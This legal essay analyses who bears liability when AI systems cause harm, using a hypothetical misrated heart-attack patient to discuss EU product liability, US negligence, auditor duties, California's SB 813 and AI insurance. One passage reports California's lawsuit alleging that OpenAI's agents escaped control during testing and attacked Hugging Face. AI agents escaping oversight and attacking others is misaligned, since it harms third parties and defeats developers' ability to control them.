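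### Presumptions in European product law

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), deals directly with this problem. It counts software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 directive, and lawyers have long disputed whether that directive covers software.

Marek would not have to prove that anyone was careless. He could sue the maker of the triage software, and also the developer of the underlying model if a defect in the model made the software defective. If the maker is outside the EU, he could sue the importer. The hospital is liable under the Directive only if it counts as a manufacturer, for example because it built the software for its own use or substantially modified it. None of them can limit their liability to him by contract.

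A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Marek still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. But if he gives the court enough facts to make his claim plausible, such as a cardiologist's opinion that his symptoms called for urgent tests, the court orders the maker to disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. That could include test results, complaints about similar cases and the history of updates. The court can protect trade secrets, and it can require the maker to present evidence in an understandable form rather than as a file of several billion weights.

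If the maker fails to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective, meaning it treats the defect as proved unless the maker disproves it. The court does the same if the software broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if the injury came from an obvious malfunction, such as rating an unconscious patient as low priority. Once Marek has established a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused his injury if such defects typically cause that kind of injury.

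The maker might disclose everything and still leave Marek's rating unexplained, in which case a broader presumption in the Directive may apply. If technical or scientific complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect, the causal link or both, Marek only has to show that what he can't prove is likely. According to the Directive's preamble, someone suing over an AI system does not have to explain which of its characteristics make proof so hard. Suppose the maker's own tests show that the software often overlooks heart attacks in patients with back pain. A court could find it likely that the software was defective and that the defect affected Marek's rating, and presume both.

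How much this helps depends on the country. German judges normally have to be convinced that a fact is true, so having to show only that it is likely would make a claim considerably easier to prove. Irish courts already require only that a fact be more likely than not, so Marek would gain little there unless judges read "likely" as a lower standard.

The maker can rebut any of these presumptions. It might show that the software recognises Marek's pattern of symptoms as well as experienced doctors do, or that a corrected version gives him the same rating. It could also present medical evidence that he would have suffered the same damage in hospital. Blaming the nurse would help less, because the maker's liability isn't reduced when someone else's mistake contributed to the damage along with the defect.

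Another defence could matter more for learned systems. A maker is not liable if it proves that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The maker must show more than that nobody can explain the model's calculations, since ordinary testing might have revealed that the software overlooks back pain. The defence might cover a fault that appears only with a rare combination of words, and skilled auditors have missed faults that researchers planted. Member states can keep existing national rules that exclude this defence, or introduce new ones for particular kinds of product.

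The Directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the owner used the property only for work, and the loss of data not used for work. Marek could claim lost wages because they result from his injury. Ana, the loan applicant whose letter mentioned a Hindu temple, could not use the Directive because it covers neither refused loans nor discrimination.

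### Careless hospitals and the right to an explanation

If the software was sound but the hospital used it badly, Marek needs a claim based on fault, and national law mostly governs such claims. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for these cases in 2022. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* describes it as setting common rules on disclosing information and on the burden of proof. Under the proposal, if Marek proved that the hospital had ignored the maker's instruction to enter every patient's blood pressure, and showed that this was reasonably likely to have influenced his rating, the court could have presumed that it did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and withdrew it later that year.

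EU data protection law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. The EU's Court of Justice clarified this right in February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible account of how the system had actually used her personal data to reach its result. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complex formula would not. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer can see.

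A company can provide that kind of explanation even for a model whose decisions nobody can fully trace, by changing the inputs and running the model again. Ana could use the right to an explanation if her bank were in the EU. Marek's position is less certain, because the right covers decisions based solely on automated processing and a nurse was involved in his. In 2023 the same court treated a credit score as such a decision when lenders relied heavily on it, so Marek's lawyer would want to know how often nurses overruled the software. An explanation wouldn't pay for his treatment, but it might make his claim against the maker plausible enough for a court to order disclosure.

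### Negligence and accidents in American law

In the United States, Marek would rely mainly on state law. The California Legislature summarises that state's general rule as making people responsible for injuries that result from their lack of ordinary care. He might be able to prove carelessness without tracing the rating, because the careless act may have come before the software produced it. The maker may have skipped tests on patients with unusual symptoms, or the hospital may have told nurses never to overrule the software.

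Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, takes a similar approach. *New legal framework determines who’s to blame for a rogue AI*, in The Brighter Side of News, explains that he looks for responsibility in five kinds of human choice: the system's objective, its training, its deployment, the user's instructions and the monitoring afterwards. On this view, a company that can't predict every output is still responsible for known kinds of failure. The approach helps more with fault than with causation, since Marek would still have to show that better testing would probably have changed his rating.

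Courts sometimes infer negligence from the accident itself, under the rule of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). In the classic English case, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by. The inference was reasonable because barrels rarely fall unless somebody has been careless, the warehouse's owner controlled the barrel, and the victim did nothing to cause the accident. The rule fits Marek's case poorly because careful doctors also miss heart attacks, and because the hospital, the maker and the model's developer all had some control over what happened.

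California's Supreme Court relaxed the requirement of control in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944). A patient had woken from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder and could not know who had hurt him, so the court let him call on everyone who had been in charge of him to explain. Marek's lawyer could ask for the same treatment, but a missed heart attack is much weaker evidence of carelessness than an injury to a healthy shoulder during an appendix operation.

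A product liability claim would also be difficult, because American courts have not settled whether software is a product, and many states require anyone who claims a design was defective to show that a reasonable alternative would have been safer. Marek could point to an earlier version that recognised his symptoms. He could also demand relevant documents from the companies before trial, much as in Europe. But if he could not trace the decision from them, he could not rely on a presumption like the EU's for complex technology.

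A California law known as AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* still allows evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable and other people's share of the blame. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". Under this law, the triage software's maker could not argue that the model acted by itself, but it could still argue that Marek has not proved that any flaw affected his rating.

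Which company pays may then depend on the companies' contracts. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one of the biggest AI providers now makes its business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Marek never signed such a contract, so it would not normally stop him from suing the provider, but the contract could require the software's maker to cover the cost.

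### Claims that avoid the single decision

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's hiring software and got none of them. One rejection came at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. His 2023 lawsuit, *Mobley v. Workday*, relies on disparate impact, the doctrine that a practice that disadvantages a protected group can be unlawful even if nobody intended it and nobody can explain any single rejection. The defendant can still justify the practice, for instance by showing in a race case that it is job-related and necessary for the business.

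In July 2024 a federal judge let Mobley's case against Workday go ahead on the theory that the company had acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 the judge allowed Mobley to pursue his age discrimination claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. President Trump has told federal agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, but private claimants like Mobley can still bring them.

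Injury law has no real equivalent. If the triage software missed twice as many heart attacks in women as in men, a discrimination claim might force the hospital to stop using it. But a woman who wanted compensation for her own heart attack would still have to show that better software would probably have caught it.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' July attack on Hugging Face, and the state's case also avoids tracing individual decisions. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. If the court accepts this argument, the state won't have to explain why any particular agent joined in, because the company would be at fault for deciding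 to run the test.

California is suing OpenAI for unfair competition, which includes misleading statements about safety, and for public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state wants the court to order changes at OpenAI, confiscate profits from the alleged misconduct and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. If each of the 80 or so incidents in the complaint counted as one violation, the penalty would be only about $200,000 per defendant, so the ordered changes and the confiscated profits probably matter more.

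OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single out one company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims. A similar suit over triage software might get a dangerous product withdrawn, but it would not pay for Marek's treatment.

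### What Congress might change

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new rules (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*). Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told Eastland it is unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, and whether users share responsibility for what they tell the models to do. Several proposals would answer these questions, but none had become law by early December 2026.

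*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This rule would clearly benefit Hugging Face. It might not help Marek, because a court could decide that the nurse, rather than the model, took the action that harmed him. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy covers only hacking by AI agents. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would make developers liable if they had reason to know of an agent's hacking abilities and failed to provide reasonable safeguards.

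Marek would gain more from the AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025 and which would classify AI systems as products. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*, claimants could use circumstantial evidence to support an inference that a system was defective if the harm was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause. To prove a design defect, they would usually still have to show that a reasonable alternative design was feasible.

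A bill by Senator Cynthia Lummis takes the opposite approach. It would protect developers that publicly disclose how their systems work and leave doctors and other professionals responsible for errors, according to The Independent's *AI companies could soon be protected from most lawsuits*. Marek would then have to sue people who know less about the software than its maker and are less able to fix it.

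### Strict liability and reversed burdens of proof

The maker can usually prevent injuries like Marek's more cheaply than anyone else. It can test the software on thousands of past cases, and a single fix protects patients in every hospital that uses it. The hospital can decide when nurses should overrule the software, but Marek could do almost nothing to prevent the injury. The maker also holds the test results and update history. The hospital holds the patients' records and often the logs, and the developer of the underlying model holds the model and its training data.

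Suppose better testing would cost the maker €1 million a year and prevent ten injuries that cost €200,000 each. The testing is worth doing because it prevents €2 million in losses. But if only three of the ten injured patients can prove their case, the maker expects to pay €600,000 in compensation and makes more money by not testing.

Under strict liability, the claimant doesn't have to prove fault. If the other seven patients lacked only proof of carelessness, they would now win too, and the maker would pay for the tests. If they couldn't prove that the software caused their injury, they would still lose. Strict liability therefore suits the Hugging Face attack, where everyone knows whose agents were responsible, better than it suits Marek's case.

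The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has drafted a model state law that would declare the development of frontier models abnormally dangerous and make developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. The Institute for Law & AI makes a similar case, arguing that developers should ask what would make a system safe rather than which requirements they must meet to satisfy the attorney general. In response to the objection that strict liability would inhibit innovation, the institute notes that developers would pay only for harm they cause.

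The case for strict liability is weaker for products whose benefits go mostly to people other than the maker. Triage software might prevent 50 injuries a year and cause ten. The maker would have to compensate the ten people injured but would receive nothing from the 50 it protected. A hospital that kept relying on nurses would be liable only when a nurse was careless. Strict liability could therefore keep a safer system out of hospitals unless they would pay more for it.

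Reversing the burden of proof on causation would help the seven patients, but it could make the maker pay for injuries it did not cause. Suppose 40 patients have heart attacks after the software sends them home, and a defect caused ten of the heart attacks. A maker that can't disprove any of the claims would pay €8 million, although the defect caused only €2 million of the harm. The EU reduces this risk by requiring claimants to show that a defect or causal link is likely before the court presumes it.

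### Who would keep the records?

The burden of proof also affects whether companies keep records. Suppose Marek's claim is worth €500,000 and a full log would prove his case 40% of the time. Without a log, suppose he wins 10% of the time if he has to prove his case, and 90% of the time if the maker has to disprove it. The table shows what the maker should expect to pay.

| Who has the burden of proof? | Without a log | With a full log | Effect of keeping the log |
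|---|---|---|---|
| Marek | €50,000 | €200,000 | Costs the maker €150,000 |
| The maker | €450,000 | €200,000 | Saves the maker €250,000 |

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that thorough documentation reduces responsible developers' exposure to liability. With these figures, that is true only if the maker has the burden of proof. A much more careful maker, whose logs would prove a claimant's case only 5% of the time, would save money by keeping logs no matter which side has the burden of proof.

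OpenAI told California's attorney general that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and the state now uses this figure against it. A company that monitored its agents less closely would have had fewer incidents to report. But in the complaint, the state also faults OpenAI for missing signs that its agents had escaped, so knowing less would not necessarily have protected the company.

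Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, a defendant has to disclose only the evidence at its disposal, so a court can't order a hospital or a maker to produce a log that it never kept. The AI Act partly fills this gap by classing emergency triage systems as high-risk. Once its rules for such systems apply, hospitals will have to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. But Marek has three years to sue from the time he knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and who is liable. Unless another law requires the hospital to keep the log for longer, it could lawfully delete the log before he contacts a lawyer.

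American courts can punish a company for destroying evidence once it should expect a lawsuit, but this rule does not cover logs the company never created. In federal court, a judge can tell the jury to assume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the company meant to deprive the other side of them.

Hospitals and makers could instead be required to keep logs for as long as patients can sue, with a presumption against whichever fails to. For injuries like Marek's, this would probably achieve more than strict liability alone. The presumption should not apply to a maker when the hospital deleted the log, because the maker could not have prevented the deletion by being more careful.

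## What does the auditor answer for?

Suppose the maker of Marek's triage software had hired an auditor a year before his heart attack. The auditor ran 5,000 past emergency cases through the software and reported that it met the maker's accuracy target. The report also listed what the auditor had not examined, including patients with unusual symptoms. The hospital read the report before buying the software. Marek now wants compensation, and the hospital wants a refund.

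The auditor's clearest duty is to its client, the maker. It promised in a contract to work with reasonable skill, so the maker can claim if careless work costs it money. The auditor did not guarantee that it would find every fault, so it has kept its promise if it ran proper tests and still missed a rare one. The contract often caps what the maker can recover. Marek and the hospital never signed that contract, so they would have to show that the auditor owed them a duty too.

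### The lender who trusted the accounts

In 1924 the accountants Touche, Niven & Company certified the accounts of Fred Stern & Company, a New York rubber importer. They knew that Stern would show the certificate to lenders and supplied 32 copies, but they did not know who the lenders would be. The accounts showed a net worth of about $1 million, but Stern was insolvent, and its books included large sums that no customer owed. A finance company called Ultramares relied on the certificate, lent Stern money and lost it when Stern collapsed.

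In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), New York's highest court held that the accountants were not liable to Ultramares for negligence, although a jury had found them negligent. Chief Judge Benjamin Cardozo feared that one careless slip could make accountants liable "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". But accountants who certified accounts without genuinely believing in them could be liable for fraud to the people they deceived, and the court allowed a new trial on that claim.

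Courts in some other states are less strict. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), California's Supreme Court held that a careless auditor can be liable to outsiders whose decisions it meant to influence, but not to everyone who reads the report. The hospital might qualify if the auditor knew the maker wanted the report for this particular sale, but probably not if the hospital had found the report on the maker's website.

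These cases concern lost money, but courts are generally more willing to compensate physical injury. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California appeal court let a woman who had slipped in new shoes sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping*, which had given the shoes its seal of approval. She had relied on the seal when she bought them. Marek had never heard of the audit, so he would have to argue that he was hurt because the hospital relied on it.

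### The certifier and the breast implants

The French company PIP sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women, and filled many of the implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it had declared. TÜV Rheinland, a German certification firm, had approved PIP's quality system as its notified body under EU law. It visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and never inspected its business records or tested an implant. The fraud came to light in 2010. PIP went bankrupt, which left TÜV Rheinland as one of the few defendants with money.

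Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. In February 2017, in case C-219/15, the EU's Court of Justice held that notified bodies, which certify medical devices, had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But if a notified body had evidence that a device might break the rules, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court said the rules existed to protect patients, but left national law to decide whether a careless certifier had to compensate them. Schmitt lost her case in Germany.

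TÜV Rheinland fared worse in France. In 2018 the country's highest civil court overturned a judgment in its favour, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found that it had been negligent. A central point against it was that PIP's records, which the certifier could have checked without cutting open any implants, would have shown that the company was buying far too little of the approved gel for the number of implants it sold.

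### When the report lists its gaps

The list of gaps helps the triage auditor defend against both claims. The hospital can hardly say it relied on a finding about unusual symptoms when the auditor stated in the report that there was none. Marek never agreed to the report's terms, but the list shows how much work the auditor had taken on. Unless a law required more, a court would be reluctant to blame the auditor for skipping tests outside that work.

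The list protects the auditor much less if the auditor saw signs of trouble. Suppose the auditor read the maker's complaint file, which contained a dozen reports of missed heart attacks in patients with back pain. Under the Court of Justice's ruling, a notified body could not ignore evidence like that, and Marek could argue that any competent auditor would have followed it up. The list might also fail to protect the auditor if it was vague or incomplete, or if the auditor let the maker advertise a seal of approval without the list.

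Marek would still have to prove that a careful audit would have prevented his injury. He would need to show that the auditor would have found the fault, and that the maker would then have fixed it, or the hospital would have stopped using the software, before he arrived. This may be even harder to prove than the maker's responsibility for the injury.

### What a pass is worth to the developer

According to Brundage and colleagues, a favourable audit could help clear a company in court by showing that it followed best practice and that the blame may lie elsewhere, for example with the product's user. In Marek's case, the user would be the hospital or the nurse. The hospital could in turn present the audit as evidence that it had chosen the software carefully.

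But passing an audit is normally only evidence of care. In the *T.J. Hooper* case (1932), a US appeals court held the owner of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court said a whole industry could be careless. An industry's audit standard could be too lax in the same way. A pass also matters less where liability does not depend on carelessness, as under the EU's product liability rules.

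A long list of gaps protects the auditor but weakens the maker's defence. If the auditor did not examine unusual symptoms, for example, the maker can't use the report to show that it took care over them. A maker that expects lawsuits therefore has a reason to press for a short list.

### How California's legal shield disappeared

The first AI version of California's SB 813, in March 2025, would have let private certifiers chosen by the attorney general certify AI systems whose developers took "heightened care". If a certified system then injured someone or damaged property, certification would have been a complete defence to a lawsuit, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

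The case for this protection is that certification was voluntary, so companies needed a reason to seek it. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, argued that protection from injury claims would give companies the legal certainty to innovate. The public would also have benefited, because heightened care is more than the ordinary care already required by law. Such a trade could prevent more injuries than it left uncompensated if few companies would otherwise let outsiders examine their systems and if the certifiers were good at finding faults.

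The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) sets out the case against a bill that would have limited lawsuits over certified AI products. It gives the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in its certified self-driving cars but deploys them anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. Under the bill, the family could not have sued the company or the software's developer, even for negligence. The only penalty the bill provided for the certifier was the possible loss of its right to certify. Companies would also have had a reason not to look for dangers in certified products, since knowing about them might make any resulting harm look intentional.

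The committee also expected that certifiers would lower their standards to compete for clients, a danger that grows when a certificate brings immunity. Fathom had its own interest in certification. It told the committee that it was one of probably only a handful of organisations that could qualify as certifiers.

The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, told the committee that the shield was unnecessary. They argued that courts could already treat compliance with a good standard as evidence of care, and should be free to disregard a bad one. These lawyers earn their living from injury claims, but their argument is sound. Companies would also still have some reason to be audited without the shield.

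The bill's author gave way in stages:

| Version of SB 813 | What would certification or an audit do in court? | What could Marek do? |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Defeat any injury claim except one for intentional misconduct | Sue only if he could prove intent |
| May 2025 | Create a presumption that the developer took reasonable care | Rebut it with evidence of carelessness |
| January 2026 | Have no special effect | Sue under the ordinary rules |
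| Enacted, September 2026 | Count as relevant but not conclusive | Sue, and dispute how much the audit proves |

The May 2025 presumption would have changed less than it seems. Anyone suing for negligence must already produce evidence of carelessness, and the same evidence could have rebutted the presumption. It would mainly have helped developers get weak claims dismissed early, and perhaps impress juries. After the presumption was dropped, the trade association TechNet complained that the bill "lacks clear incentives", according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026). Fathom also changed its pitch. Its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* offers companies a trusted signal and "legal clarity", but does not mention protection from lawsuits.

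The final wording came from amendments described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026). It is close to what the Consumer Attorneys said courts could do anyway. It refers to the performance of an audit, not its result, so a claimant might use a bad report as readily as a developer uses a good one. It also covers only audits that follow a standard "identified" under SB 813 as enacted. The state no longer has to write such standards itself, so courts may have to decide which ones count.

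### What auditors are asking for

A large claim could ruin an auditor. Suppose an auditor charges $300,000, has a 1% chance of missing a fault that does $100 million of harm, and would have to pay for all of it. Its expected liability is $1 million, more than three times its fee. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors in this position may sensibly refuse to examine the riskiest systems, which need audits most.

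A legal cap on damages would solve this problem but create another. With a cap of $3 million, the auditor's expected liability falls to $30,000. If another $100,000 of testing would halve the chance of missing the fault, it would save the auditor $500,000 in expected liability without the cap but only $15,000 with it, so the capped auditor has no financial reason to do it. An auditor with only $3 million and no insurance has much the same incentive even without a cap, because it can't pay more than it has.

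Auditors fear two kinds of lawsuit, and the case for protection is much stronger for one than for the other. A developer might sue over an honest report that hurt its sales or share price. It might also suspend the accounts of researchers who test its models without permission. Brundage and colleagues propose a safe harbour for auditors and researchers who act in good faith, follow established best practice, disclose problems responsibly and do not misuse confidential information. Developers could promise much of this by contract without waiting for a law.

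The other kind of lawsuit comes from victims such as Marek, who say that the auditor missed something. Protecting auditors from these lawsuits would deny compensation to injured people and reward careless work. Brundage and colleagues want to avoid cases where neither the developer nor the auditor is liable. They are also wary of protecting developers from liability, and think the case for doing so is strongest when users deliberately misuse a system in ways that best practice could not have prevented. They say that giving a company broad immunity in exchange for a shallow audit would be "something for nothing".

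Practising auditors mostly want their legal position to be clear. Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence told Fathom that legal protection for independent evaluators is among the most useful things legislation could provide. Shea Brown of BABL AI wants specialist insurance, because general professional policies were not designed for this work. The California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups, by contrast, have said that auditors should face legal consequences for negligence. Their members include companies that might sue an auditor, but holding auditors responsible for negligence also protects the public.

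Professional indemnity insurance would let auditors take on risky clients and still leave money for victims. The EU's AI Act already requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance, unless their government accepts the liability. Professional indemnity policies usually cover claims made during the policy year, whenever the work took place. An auditor therefore has to keep renewing its policy to stay covered for past audits, and could lose that cover if its insurer added an AI exclusion. Insurers could also charge less to auditors that find more planted faults.

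### Can insurers price AI risk?

To set a premium, an insurer estimates how often it will have to pay and how much, then adds its costs and a margin. Both are hard to estimate for AI systems because there are few past claims to learn from and the systems change quickly. The insurer also knows less about a system than its developer does. If it charges everyone the same price, the safest companies may find the cover too expensive and leave. The remaining customers are riskier, so the price has to rise.

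Insurers face a further problem when many businesses use the same model, because their losses can come all at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million loss in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer should expect to pay about $10 million a year, and rarely more than $20 million. If instead one fault in a shared model would hit all 1,000, it would pay nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $1 billion in the other. The average is the same, but few insurers could survive the bad year. Brundage and colleagues therefore think insurance suits the everyday risks of using AI better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

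Some insurers have refused the risk. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The broadest excludes bodily injury and property damage as well as claims such as defamation. If the triage software's maker had a policy with this exclusion, its insurer could refuse to pay Marek, and he might win his case against a company that could not afford to compensate him. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted a broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies. It applies to any use, deployment or development of AI, so a policy with that exclusion could be almost worthless to an AI auditor.

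Older insurance policies often don't mention AI, so nobody knows whether they cover it until someone makes a claim. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI, and to require frontier developers that sell to the state to have insurance that explicitly covers it. Businesses that discovered they were uninsured would then have a reason to prefer audited models.

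Other insurers examine the AI system before insuring it. The AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) has written a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, which covers areas such as security, privacy and reliability. It links certification to insurance and has advertised cover of up to $50 million. In 2025, Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering policies through Lloyd's of London that can pay out when an AI system performs worse than it did in an initial assessment.

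There is little public evidence that a good audit makes insurance cheaper. Brundage and colleagues cite AIUC-1 as an example of how insurers could offer better terms to businesses that use audited models, but they give no premium figures. They also say that the cyber insurance market struggled until standard security assessments gave insurers enough data, which is somewhat encouraging. A convincing test for AI would compare premiums and later claims for similar companies with and without an audit.

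Two of Brundage's co-authors work for AIUC, which would gain if more companies bought audits and insurance together. A firm that earns a commission while another insurer pays the claims has less reason than that insurer to want accurate audits, and may prefer a standard that many customers can pass. Companies may also be less open with an auditor who works for their insurer. If the triage software's maker disclosed complaints about missed heart attacks, the insurer could raise the maker's premium or refuse to cover it.
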